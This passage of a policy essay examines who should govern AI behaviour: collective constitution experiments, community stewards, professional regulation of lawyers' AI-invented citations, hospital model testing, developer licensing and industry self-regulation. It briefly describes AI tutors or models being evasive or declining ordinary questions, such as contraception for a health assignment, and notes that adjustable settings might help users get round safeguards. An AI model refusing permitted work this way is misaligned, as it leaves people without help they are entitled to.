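An institution that rents an AI system relies largely on the supplier's documents. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guidance page from the University of California, San Francisco, directs readers to OpenAI's own documents on usage, safety, privacy, security and intended behaviour. These are useful for holding a supplier to its commitments, but a school that wants to know how its AI tutor treats essays by pupils who are still learning English will have to test it on some of those essays.

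It is easy to underestimate the cost of either renting a model or running one. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If each of the network's 10,000 pupils uses 20,000 tokens a day for 180 days, the network needs 36 billion tokens a year, which cost $36,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per million. That would pay only a fraction of one engineer's salary, so renting is much cheaper. At ten dollars per million the bill is $360,000, and running a model starts to look sensible, especially for a task that may not need the best one, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Stanger mentions a chip announced in May 2026 that lets a home computer run a model with 120 billion parameters. One such machine might serve a classroom, but it could not serve several thousand pupils at the same time.

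A consortium of school networks, or an education ministry, could run the servers for all the networks and let each keep its own instructions and its own fixed version of the model. Providing the computing would be a way to meet the duty to help that Pius XI attached to subsidiarity. It would also create a new higher body, which could later decide that supporting a separate version for each network is too expensive.

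Under both arrangements, the network can use a line of instructions to tell the tutor not to write pupils' essays. The arrangements differ more over refusals. If the safeguards for under-18s make a rented tutor evasive about contraception in a health assignment, the network can complain or change supplier, but it cannot switch the safeguards off. With its own copy, it could train out the evasiveness, but it would then be responsible for anything else the training removed and would have no supplier to call if a pupil were hurt.

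### Asking the public what a model should do

A developer can keep a model's parameters and still ask the public how the model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares draft answers against a written list of principles and training favours the answers that fit better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. After moderators removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained. The researchers took those with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, and reworded them as training instructions. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

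The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored almost identically in mathematics and general knowledge, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public model declined to answer political questions more often.

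*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this voting method is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The software sorted voters into two groups by their pattern of votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller had backed a statement, about three quarters of all voters would have supported it, but its score would have been 0.38, far below the 0.723 needed. The larger group therefore could not simply outvote the smaller, but the scoring protected only those two groups. Deaf people, for example, could have been scattered across both and lost every vote that mattered to them.

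The company's method also limited what the public could ask for. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model any means of reporting. The researchers chose the cut-off, merged similar statements and did the rewording. They had no direct measure of whether the finished model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from the experiment, but the participants had no way to insist on their other ideas.

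OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of contentious prompts. A model applying the company's rulebook ranked the same answers and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. They differed mostly over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is uncertain because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI staff adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred or rejected others, and did not check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI also warned that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher the rule sits in the hierarchy.

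Since its work with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project has moved towards letting groups do more for themselves. Its November 2025 blog post *Community Models* describes a scheme in which a community writes its own constitution for a model. Its *Community Model Library* includes an online business community in Morocco, a research network on maintenance and repair, and a university class, so the scale is still small.

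The Collective Intelligence Project has gone further in its work on testing. *Democracy and AI* (2025), its annual review, reports that it worked with Sri Lankan civil society groups before the 2025 local elections and found that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical questions about voting, often even when prompted with local details. In India, it worked with the data company Karya and Microsoft Research to build a test of more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages, scored by hand by workers paid by the task. A ministry can use such tests to decide which models to avoid buying, though the tests do not change the models themselves. The organisation reports that governments in India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka have used its tests for oversight and purchasing.

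The same review reports a finding that complicates the case for handing decisions to local bodies. In the project's 2025 consultations, which involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.

### Krier's layers and Stanger's stewards

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) in a personal capacity. He expects people to have AI agents that bargain for them over noise, traffic and pollution. The idea draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that neighbours could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were easy enough. Krier proposes nested layers of control over these agents. The law is the outermost layer, and no agent may help with a crime. Within the law, competing companies set their own terms, and within those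 terms each person tunes the agent to their own values. Krier leaves catastrophic risks, such as an easy recipe for a pathogen, to the state, because nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release one.

Krier's argument depends most on the middle layer, the company. He calls it a voluntary association and trusts competition to keep it loyal because, he says, switching costs are approaching zero. That is only partly true for the school network, which might redirect its software to another supplier in an afternoon but could need a term to test the new tutor, rewrite the instructions and renegotiate the handling of children's data. The pupil, whose essay it is, isn't the customer. Krier says his three layers are a simplification and there could be many more, so a school or a union could sit between the company and the individual, but he doesn't say what authority it would have. In *Gradual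 paths to collective flourishing*, a critic on the forum LessWrong likes the bottom-up coordination but regrets the attachment to personal agents, and asks why anyone should wait for more advanced AI before starting.

Stanger begins with the institutions that Krier leaves out. She wants dangerous capabilities reserved for users who prove who they are. She also wants operators to be able to show what their machines run without reading what users do, and users to be able to take their accumulated history to a competitor. Most of all, she wants a federation of local stewards, small AI systems that each serve one community. She takes the idea of the steward from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green of Oxford. Her example is a county historical society whose system uses a century of deeds and newspapers to answer questions and cites the box and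 folder. A resident who spots a misdated photograph can correct the archive. The system shuts down after three years unless the society's board votes to renew its charter.

She would start with 100 to 150 civil-society institutions, especially public libraries, at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. She estimates that the full version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. The sunset clause is the best part of the design because it makes the community decide again whether to keep the system instead of letting it continue by default. The essay is less clear about where the underlying model comes from. A county's deeds and newspapers contain far too little text to teach a system fluent English, so most stewards would probably build on someone else's open-weight model.

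She offers Taiwan as proof that the approach works. In 2024, when scam advertisements using faked videos of real people were widespread there, the digital ministry chose 447 representative citizens by text-message lottery to deliberate online. Many at first wanted to force platforms to make their algorithms transparent, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government had worked the citizens' concerns into anti-fraud legislation. This is good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate on technical rules, and that their first answers, the kind OpenAI collected, may differ from their views after deliberation. It is weaker evidence for a federation of stewards, because a national ministry convened the citizens, a national law bound the platforms, and no local body ran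 a model.

### What if the developer changes the model underneath?

In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) at the University of Notre Dame interviewed eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. Each participant received a short explanation of six Catholic principles and five design ideas for chatbots, then picked the ideas they thought fitted each principle. For subsidiarity, six of the eight people in each group chose "Power in the Parameters", which lets users adjust a model's settings.

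The groups disagreed about what else subsidiarity requires. Five theologians and two engineers also chose a design that strengthens a model's commitment to human rights, and four theologians but only one engineer argued that companies have a duty to build in ethical limits from above. "I don't see subsidiarity simply as a value of decentralization," one theologian said. With eight people in each group, none of the differences on subsidiarity was statistically significant. The researchers also mistakenly recruited a historian of Catholic social teaching, who matched almost none of the principles to a design, so the theologians' longer lists may partly reflect a habit of generous interpretation.

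One design would let a community adjust settings such as the randomness of the wording and the length of the input, but it can be criticised as superficial. *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous* (Lad, Conwill and Levis Scheirer, 2026) found that ten of the 13 technologists shown this idea thought it would do more good than harm, though some worried that it would help users get round safeguards. A community gains little power from shallow settings, but control over deeper ones can undo protections.

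The objection applies to more than settings. A community can spend a year writing a constitution or a set of instructions for a model, and the developer can then replace that model. The tutor then behaves differently under the same instructions. Stanger points out that even an agent on the user's own computer is controlled first by its maker, if the maker wrote its permissions and can revise them.

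Her main reply is portability. She compares it to keeping a phone number when changing carriers, and thinks it makes the other promises enforceable, because a company has to take seriously a customer who can leave. The comparison makes portability sound a little easier than it is, because a phone number works identically on every network, whereas instructions written for one model can produce something quite different on another. Tests transfer best between models. If the schools keep 300 old drafts with good teachers' comments, they can use them to test any new model, whoever built it.

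Notice before a change is easier for the developer to grant, and it gives the schools time to run those tests. Its value depends on who can enforce it. Stanger recalls that Facebook set up an Oversight Board for content decisions, with funding that eventually passed $200 million, and that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without forewarning the board. A company could similarly disregard a promise of notice made only in a blog post, so the schools would want the promise in their contract, or in law if they are too small to bargain.

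A version guarantee would oblige the developer to keep the same model available for a fixed time, at least a school year in this case, so that pupils' tutor does not change the month before their exams. Old versions tie up expensive machines, so the schools would pay for the guarantee somehow, and they would also keep the old version's faults. An exception for safety repairs would require somebody to judge whether a change is a repair or a new model, because a repair that makes a model more cautious about self-harm may also change how it responds to an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

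*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) proposes to remove the cause of the objection with models that a community owns and governs, and whose core values withstand clever prompting and further training. A school network that had such a model could ignore its supplier's plans. The difficulty is that members may change their minds, so the training must let them change the model's values while preventing anyone else from doing so.

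Choices made through instructions can still matter a great deal. Teachers probably care most about whether an AI tutor comments on an essay or writes it, and one sentence of instructions settles that. The developer's control over the underlying model becomes a problem when a new version stops following that sentence. Schools could detect this with their tests in an afternoon, and they would then need the right to stay on the old version while they complain or look for another supplier.

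## Can professions govern how their members use AI?

Professions govern the person who uses the tool, so a developer that replaces its model cannot change what a medical board expects of a doctor, though it can undo a school's instructions to the model. An emergency doctor who accepts a triage ranking that sends a woman with a heart attack to the back of the queue answers to other doctors for that decision, whichever version of the model was running.

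The law reserves certain work for people who hold a professional licence, which a board or court grants after examinations and can take away. A code sets out what licence holders owe to patients, clients and courts, and anyone may complain that a member has broken it. Panels hear the serious complaints and can warn, fine, suspend or strike off members. The code is enforceable because members need the licence to do the reserved work. Accreditors inspect the places where members train and work, which matters because a doctor can hardly check an AI ranking if her hospital gives her 90 seconds per patient.

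Professions have a good claim under subsidiarity to govern how their members use AI. Emergency doctors, for example, know better than a ministry what a careful colleague would do with a doubtful AI ranking at three in the morning. But they can also easily imagine themselves in that colleague's place, and may be lenient as a result.

### The record before AI

In 1976, a court convicted Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, of forging prescriptions for pethidine, a painkiller he was addicted to. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. In 2000, a jury convicted him of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith later found that he had killed at least 215.

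Nothing in the 1976 case pointed to murder, so a stricter GMC might not have stopped Shipman. Smith's fifth report (2004) nevertheless examined how the GMC handled complaints in general, and concluded that it had too often put doctors' interests before patients' safety. Doctors elected by other doctors then held 19 of the GMC's 35 seats, and Smith wanted to end that majority. In 2008 the GMC replaced the criminal standard of proof with the lower civil one. From 2009 its council had equal numbers of doctors and lay people, all appointed. In 2012 it handed hearings to a separate tribunal service and began checking every doctor's fitness to practise every five years.

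The Shipman case also contains the best argument for keeping doctors involved, because a doctor at a neighbouring practice noticed what larger bodies missed. That doctor, Linda Reynolds, told the coroner in March 1998 that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated, found nothing and closed the inquiry, and Shipman killed again before his arrest that September.

Lawyers in England and Wales lost their self-government by a different route. The Law Society and the Bar Council both represented lawyers and disciplined them, and clients said complaints were handled slowly and with bias. In 2004 David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the system for the government. He considered moving all regulation to a state authority but instead proposed that the professions keep front-line regulation, separate it from lobbying for their members, and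 answer to a new oversight board. The Legal Services Act 2007 created that board, with a lay majority, and a complaints service independent of the profession.

Clementi's scheme is close to what Pius XI asked for, because the higher body watches and corrects while the lower one does the work. It has not prevented serious failures. The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing, and a review for the oversight board found that the solicitors' regulator had not acted adequately.

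Each American state has its own medical board, so medicine allows a comparison between lower bodies doing the same job. John Harris and Elena Byhoff (2017), in *Variations by State in Physician Disciplinary Actions by US Medical Licensure Boards*, used national records of disciplinary actions from 2010 to 2014. After adjusting for differences between the states' doctors, they found yearly rates ranging from about two actions per 1,000 doctors in Massachusetts to about eight in Delaware. Much of this gap probably reflects how readily boards act, since Delaware's doctors are unlikely to behave four times as badly. Some of it may be chance, because Delaware has few doctors. A patient's protection from a doctor who trusts an AI system too much may therefore depend on the state she lives in.

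### Lawyers and invented citations

Law offers the best evidence so far on how a profession handles AI, because its most common AI mistake leaves a public record. Language models sometimes produce plausible citations to nonexistent court decisions, an error usually called hallucination. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after lawyers filed such citations and then made misleading statements about them.

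The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association whose model rules most states adapt, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* summarises the opinion as applying existing duties to generative AI, including competence, confidentiality, candour to courts, supervision of staff and reasonable fees. The opinion is not binding by itself, because state courts control lawyers' licences.

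One passage has drawn criticism for saying that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's past experience with it justifies relying on it. Mississippi's bar copied the wording, and an article in the National Law Review objects that a state bar should not start from trust in a technology whose main professional risk is that it produces plausible falsehoods. The evidence supports the objection. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose chatbots did worse, so a specialised tool does lower the risk, but not enough for a lawyer to skip the check.

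The ABA's task force on AI ended with a second-year report, and according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), the ABA's Center for Innovation inherits its work. The states have done most to extend Opinion 512. In January 2026, Colorado's Supreme Court became the first in any American jurisdiction to put AI into its ethics rules. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), co-written by a justice of that court, calls the changes "modest and neutral". The amendments state that technology does not diminish lawyers' responsibilities, and they list the rules that its use can involve, from fees to bias. The drafters wanted text they would not have to amend with each new product.

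Other states have taken up narrower questions. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* works from existing rules, as Opinion 512 did. Oregon's bar addressed AI agents that talk to prospective clients for a firm, and NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) gives the bar's answer as "Yes, qualified." California's supreme court also asked for advice on agents, and the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* (2026) replaced a version only three years old. With fifty rule-makers, one state can try an approach before others copy it, but states can also copy a weak sentence, as Mississippi did.

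Some proposals would turn general duties into specific ones. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would specify that a lawyer's duty of candour to a court includes verifying that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Public comment closed in August 2026, and the state had not adopted the change by October. The Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval in June to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

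The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) concerns whether a diligent lawyer must find misstatements in an opponent's filing, and when she must report the opponent for discipline. Judges have begun to expect lawyers to look for such misstatements. The ABA Journal describes a Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which the court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, though it did not sanction him.

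### Have the sanctions deterred anyone?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the standard database of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by generative AI, plus some in which the use of AI was only alleged. Cronkite News (2025) reported 486 cases in October 2025, and Demir records 2,203 by 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, which is harder to spot than a case that does not exist.

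In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's separate list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October. The English High Court had already warned in June 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, that professional guidance alone was not enough.

It is unclear whether court sanctions have made filers more careful with AI. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) roughly concludes that they have not, because filings with fabricated citations kept rising each year, although many people had predicted that penalties would make filers careful. But Charlotin's database counts decisions, and nobody knows how many filings written with AI were sound or went unchallenged. If lawyers' use of AI grew faster than the number of bad filings, the average user has become more careful. Judges and opponents also look harder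 for fabricated citations than they did in 2023. Charlotin is still finding older decisions too, and the database now holds more than 900 from before 2026, up from an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025.

A large share of the filers are also outside the profession's reach, because they represent themselves and have no licence for a bar to suspend. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 came from people representing themselves and 587 from lawyers. The lawyers' entries numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. At that pace 2026 would end with about 460, a little more than double the 2025 total. That would be slower growth than in 2025, when the number rose almost fifteenfold.

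The usual penalty is too small to deter much by itself. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the American lawyers' entries that carried a dollar figure, and 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes three hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each. Skipping the check saves $900, so a $3,000 penalty outweighs the saving only if the chance of paying it exceeds 30%. The chance is probably far lower for most briefs, so deterrence has to come mainly from the threat to a lawyer's licence and reputation.

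Some courts have imposed harsher penalties. In a federal case in Oregon, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the costs and penalties came to $110,204. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case listed by Charlotin, the state's supreme court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the trial court's order, which also contained invented authorities. Judges use AI themselves. According to ComplexDiscovery, a Northwestern University study found that over 60% of federal judges use AI tools in their work.

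Courts have also lowered penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that it would probably have imposed less than $2,500 if counsel had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to correct the record after somebody catches an error, but little extra reason to look for errors beforehand. Formal discipline has developed even more slowly, and the California Courts Newsroom's *Figuring Out How to Deal With This* reported in April 2026 that courts across the country were still unsure how aggressively to pursue it.

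Newer models still invent case citations and misidentify holdings. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a lawyer had more to check. In October 2026, Demir tested newer systems by showing them passages from court opinions, each with a list of possible holdings and the option "none of these". When the right holding was missing from the list, the six text-generating models chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time.

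Demir also tested a remedy in the same experiment, accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a second model, built to return probabilities instead of text, chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, for about 1% more in computing costs. The check also made more work for people, because the share of items sent for review even though the right answer was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose how cautious to make such a check. This seems right, provided the profession sets a minimum for all firms, because a firm filing an appeal faces different stakes from a person drafting a first motion alone.

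The Ninth Circuit set that minimum fairly high. In a precedential order that Steptoe summarises, the judges held that lawyers must do more than confirm that a citation is real and roughly on point, because a competent lawyer "must also read and reason." They could enforce this because court filings are public and opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Lawyers don't file wills or private contracts for an opponent to attack, so an AI error in one may surface years later or never, and Charlotin's database does not capture it.

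### Hospitals that test, and hospitals that don't

Doctors have no opposing counsel to catch a predictive model's errors, and a wrong score usually looks like bad luck, so they depend on their hospital to test the model. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Its developer had reported considerably better accuracy.

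Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 US hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Health Affairs, 2025). Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from their electronic records supplier. Among the hospitals using models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested it for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test. Hospitals that buy a finished product and have no data scientists probably need the tests most.

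Newer figures look better. The federal office for health information technology reported that 71% of hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI, and that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Part of this steep one-year rise may come from differences in how the two analyses counted. Both rely on hospitals' self-reports, so a hospital that checked one model once may look the same as one that checks all its models every month. The gap between rich and poor hospitals remained wide, with 86% of those in larger systems using predictive AI compared with 37% of independent ones.

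A profession can respond to this by changing what it expects of workplaces, most obviously through an accreditor. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up a governance structure for AI, tell patients when AI affects their care, protect data, assess models for risk and bias, monitor them after installation, train staff, and report safety events confidentially to an independent body. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation.

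The strongest reason to make testing a condition of accreditation is that hospitals already have to satisfy the inspectors, so no new agency is needed. The strongest objection is cost, since a small rural hospital might switch off a useful model rather than pay to test it, and the shared testing that would help does not yet exist on the scale required. The duty to help implies that shared tests should be available before accreditation requires testing.

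The federal government objected to the coalition itself. Politico reported in October 2025 that Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health, denied that it spoke for the government and feared that big incumbents would use it as a cartel against start-ups. Republican members of Congress raised a similar worry in 2024 about the coalition's plan for private testing laboratories, because the companies that make the models would help design the tests. The worry is reasonable, since a coalition of the largest hospitals and suppliers might well write standards that only the largest can meet, and doctors and patients have few ways to vote its leaders out.

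But the objection does not solve the small hospital's problem. In December 2025 the same department proposed to drop its requirement that suppliers of certified record systems disclose how they developed and tested their predictive models. Without that information, a hospital would have to discover more of a model's weaknesses by itself. A government that distrusts an industry coalition could test models itself and publish the results, or pay universities to do so. Either would help hospitals more than leaving the testing to suppliers.

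### Mathematicians, who have no licence to lose

Mathematicians govern themselves without licences or disciplinary panels. Anyone may publish a proof, and the community's power comes from controlling journals, jobs, prizes and reputation. AI is a hard test of this system, because companies now solve famous problems without needing any of these.

Mathematicians have responded to AI with declarations. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding.

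AI companies follow different rules on authorship. Quanta Magazine's *What Does Authorship Mean in the Age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Neither company has broken a rule it agreed to. A university mathematician who ignored the Leiden Declaration might lose the respect of her promotion committee, but OpenAI's future does not depend on such a committee.

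The declarations seem to work better inside the field. Quanta reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, although the declarations may not be the cause. Journals could go further and require a human author who can explain each proof and answer for its errors. That rule would protect what the medallists care about, at least in the journals. A company could still announce a proof on its own website, and if software has checked every step, mathematicians would have little choice but to use the result.

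### Could AI development become a profession?

Medical and legal professional bodies govern how their members use AI systems that other people built, but the builders have no comparable body. The Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt explained why this matters in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). By then, dozens of organisations had published ethical principles for AI, many of them resembling those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of supporting conditions that AI development lacks.

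Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty that ranks above their employer's profits, while developers mostly serve companies and have no single client. Doctors have long argued over what a good doctor does, and they have generations of cases to draw on. They also use consent forms and ethics committees to put principles such as respect for patients into practice. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence, and a patient can sue her. Developers mostly face only their employer's discipline, which is little use when the employer itself is neglecting standards.

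Mittelstadt did not claim that medicine always lives up to this, and the GMC's history shows that a profession can have the right institutions for a long time and use them badly. A code of ethics also does little on its own. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software engineering students and professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas, and found that showing them the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, made no noticeable difference to their answers.

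He suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI as one remedy, but the American experience with licensing software engineers is discouraging. A professional licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013, and the national council of licensing boards abandoned it in 2019 after 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence and few laws required it, so hardly anyone had a reason to take the exam.

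Moves since then have been voluntary or partial, and none of the bodies involved can stop a person from training a frontier model. In Britain, BCS, the chartered institute for computing, argued in 2024 that anyone working on AI in a high-stakes role should be a registered professional who answers to an independent body. British learned societies have created a certificate for data scientists, and the government has begun planning professional standards for people who check AI systems, a trade that may come to resemble accountancy.

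The case for licensing people who build AI is that a licence can give its holder the power to refuse. An engineer who must sign the drawings for a bridge can decline, and her employer cannot ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead. A safety researcher at an AI company has no such power. One objection is that hundreds of people contribute to a model, so it is hard to say whose judgement was at fault when something goes wrong. Another is that licensing applies only within a jurisdiction, and a developer can train its models in another country. But a state could still require a licensed person's signature before a company sells a model in its territory, as it does for bridges designed abroad.

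Some developers have asked for more modest protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risks with the public without being punished. California adopted part of the idea in a 2025 law that protects employees responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A doctor in Linda Reynolds's position has an explicit professional duty to speak up, while the employees covered by the California law have a right to do so but no code that obliges them to.

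## Do industry associations keep their members in line?

Nobody licenses the people who build AI, but the companies that employ them could agree on rules and hold one another to them. An association of AI developers has a good claim to make such rules on grounds of ability, since its members know far more about their models than any ministry does. Its claim is weaker on spillovers, because most of the people a bad model could hurt have no connection with any member company.

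### Why rivals would police one another

Companies in the same industry share a reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the chemical industry in general. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. A clean company therefore has good reason to want dirty ones to improve, and to fear that the worst company will provoke a legislature into passing a law that covers them all. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, finds that associations impose codes only where citizens and government distrust the industry or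 think it inherently unsafe.

When one company behaves well, the others benefit for free. Suppose there are ten companies of equal size, and $6 million of safety work at any one of them would spare each of the ten $1 million in expected losses from a scandal. The work is worth $10 million to the industry, so all ten ought to do it. But each company gets back only $1 million of the $6 million it spends, and it benefits from the others' work whether or not it does its own, so none of them will pay. A penalty of more than $5 million for shirking would change that. A company big enough to bear most of the industry's losses would also have reason to pay for the work, and King and Lenox think Du Pont was roughly in that position in chemicals.

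Companies with poor records also have more reason to join an industry association, because a badge that makes all members look alike helps them most. Economists call this adverse selection. Once a company has the badge, it can neglect the work the badge stands for, which economists call moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats both, along with free riding, as basic obstacles to self-regulation.

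### Responsible Care

The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, following a Canadian model, and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as process safety and relations with a plant's neighbours. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but left them to decide how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement of ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and at the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because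 antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers an emergency report, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

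Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as the worry about badges would suggest. Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that method had little data to draw on because few firms joined or left. They cautiously conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members continued at their old pace. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

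Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and found worse results on pollution but much better ones on accidents. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut its accidents by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while a little extra solvent in the air each day does not. If that is right, an industry association may be quite good at preventing sudden, visible failures but useless against slow ones. An AI association might then work hard to stop a chatbot from helping to make a weapon but do little about one that gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write poor English.

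The association did strengthen the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the codes and that members now had to let third parties verify their security. The association later required outside certification of every member's management system. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme fulfil its promise. Certification closes the gap that King and Lenox criticised most, but it covers the management system and does not show that a plant pollutes less.

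### The nuclear operators' institute

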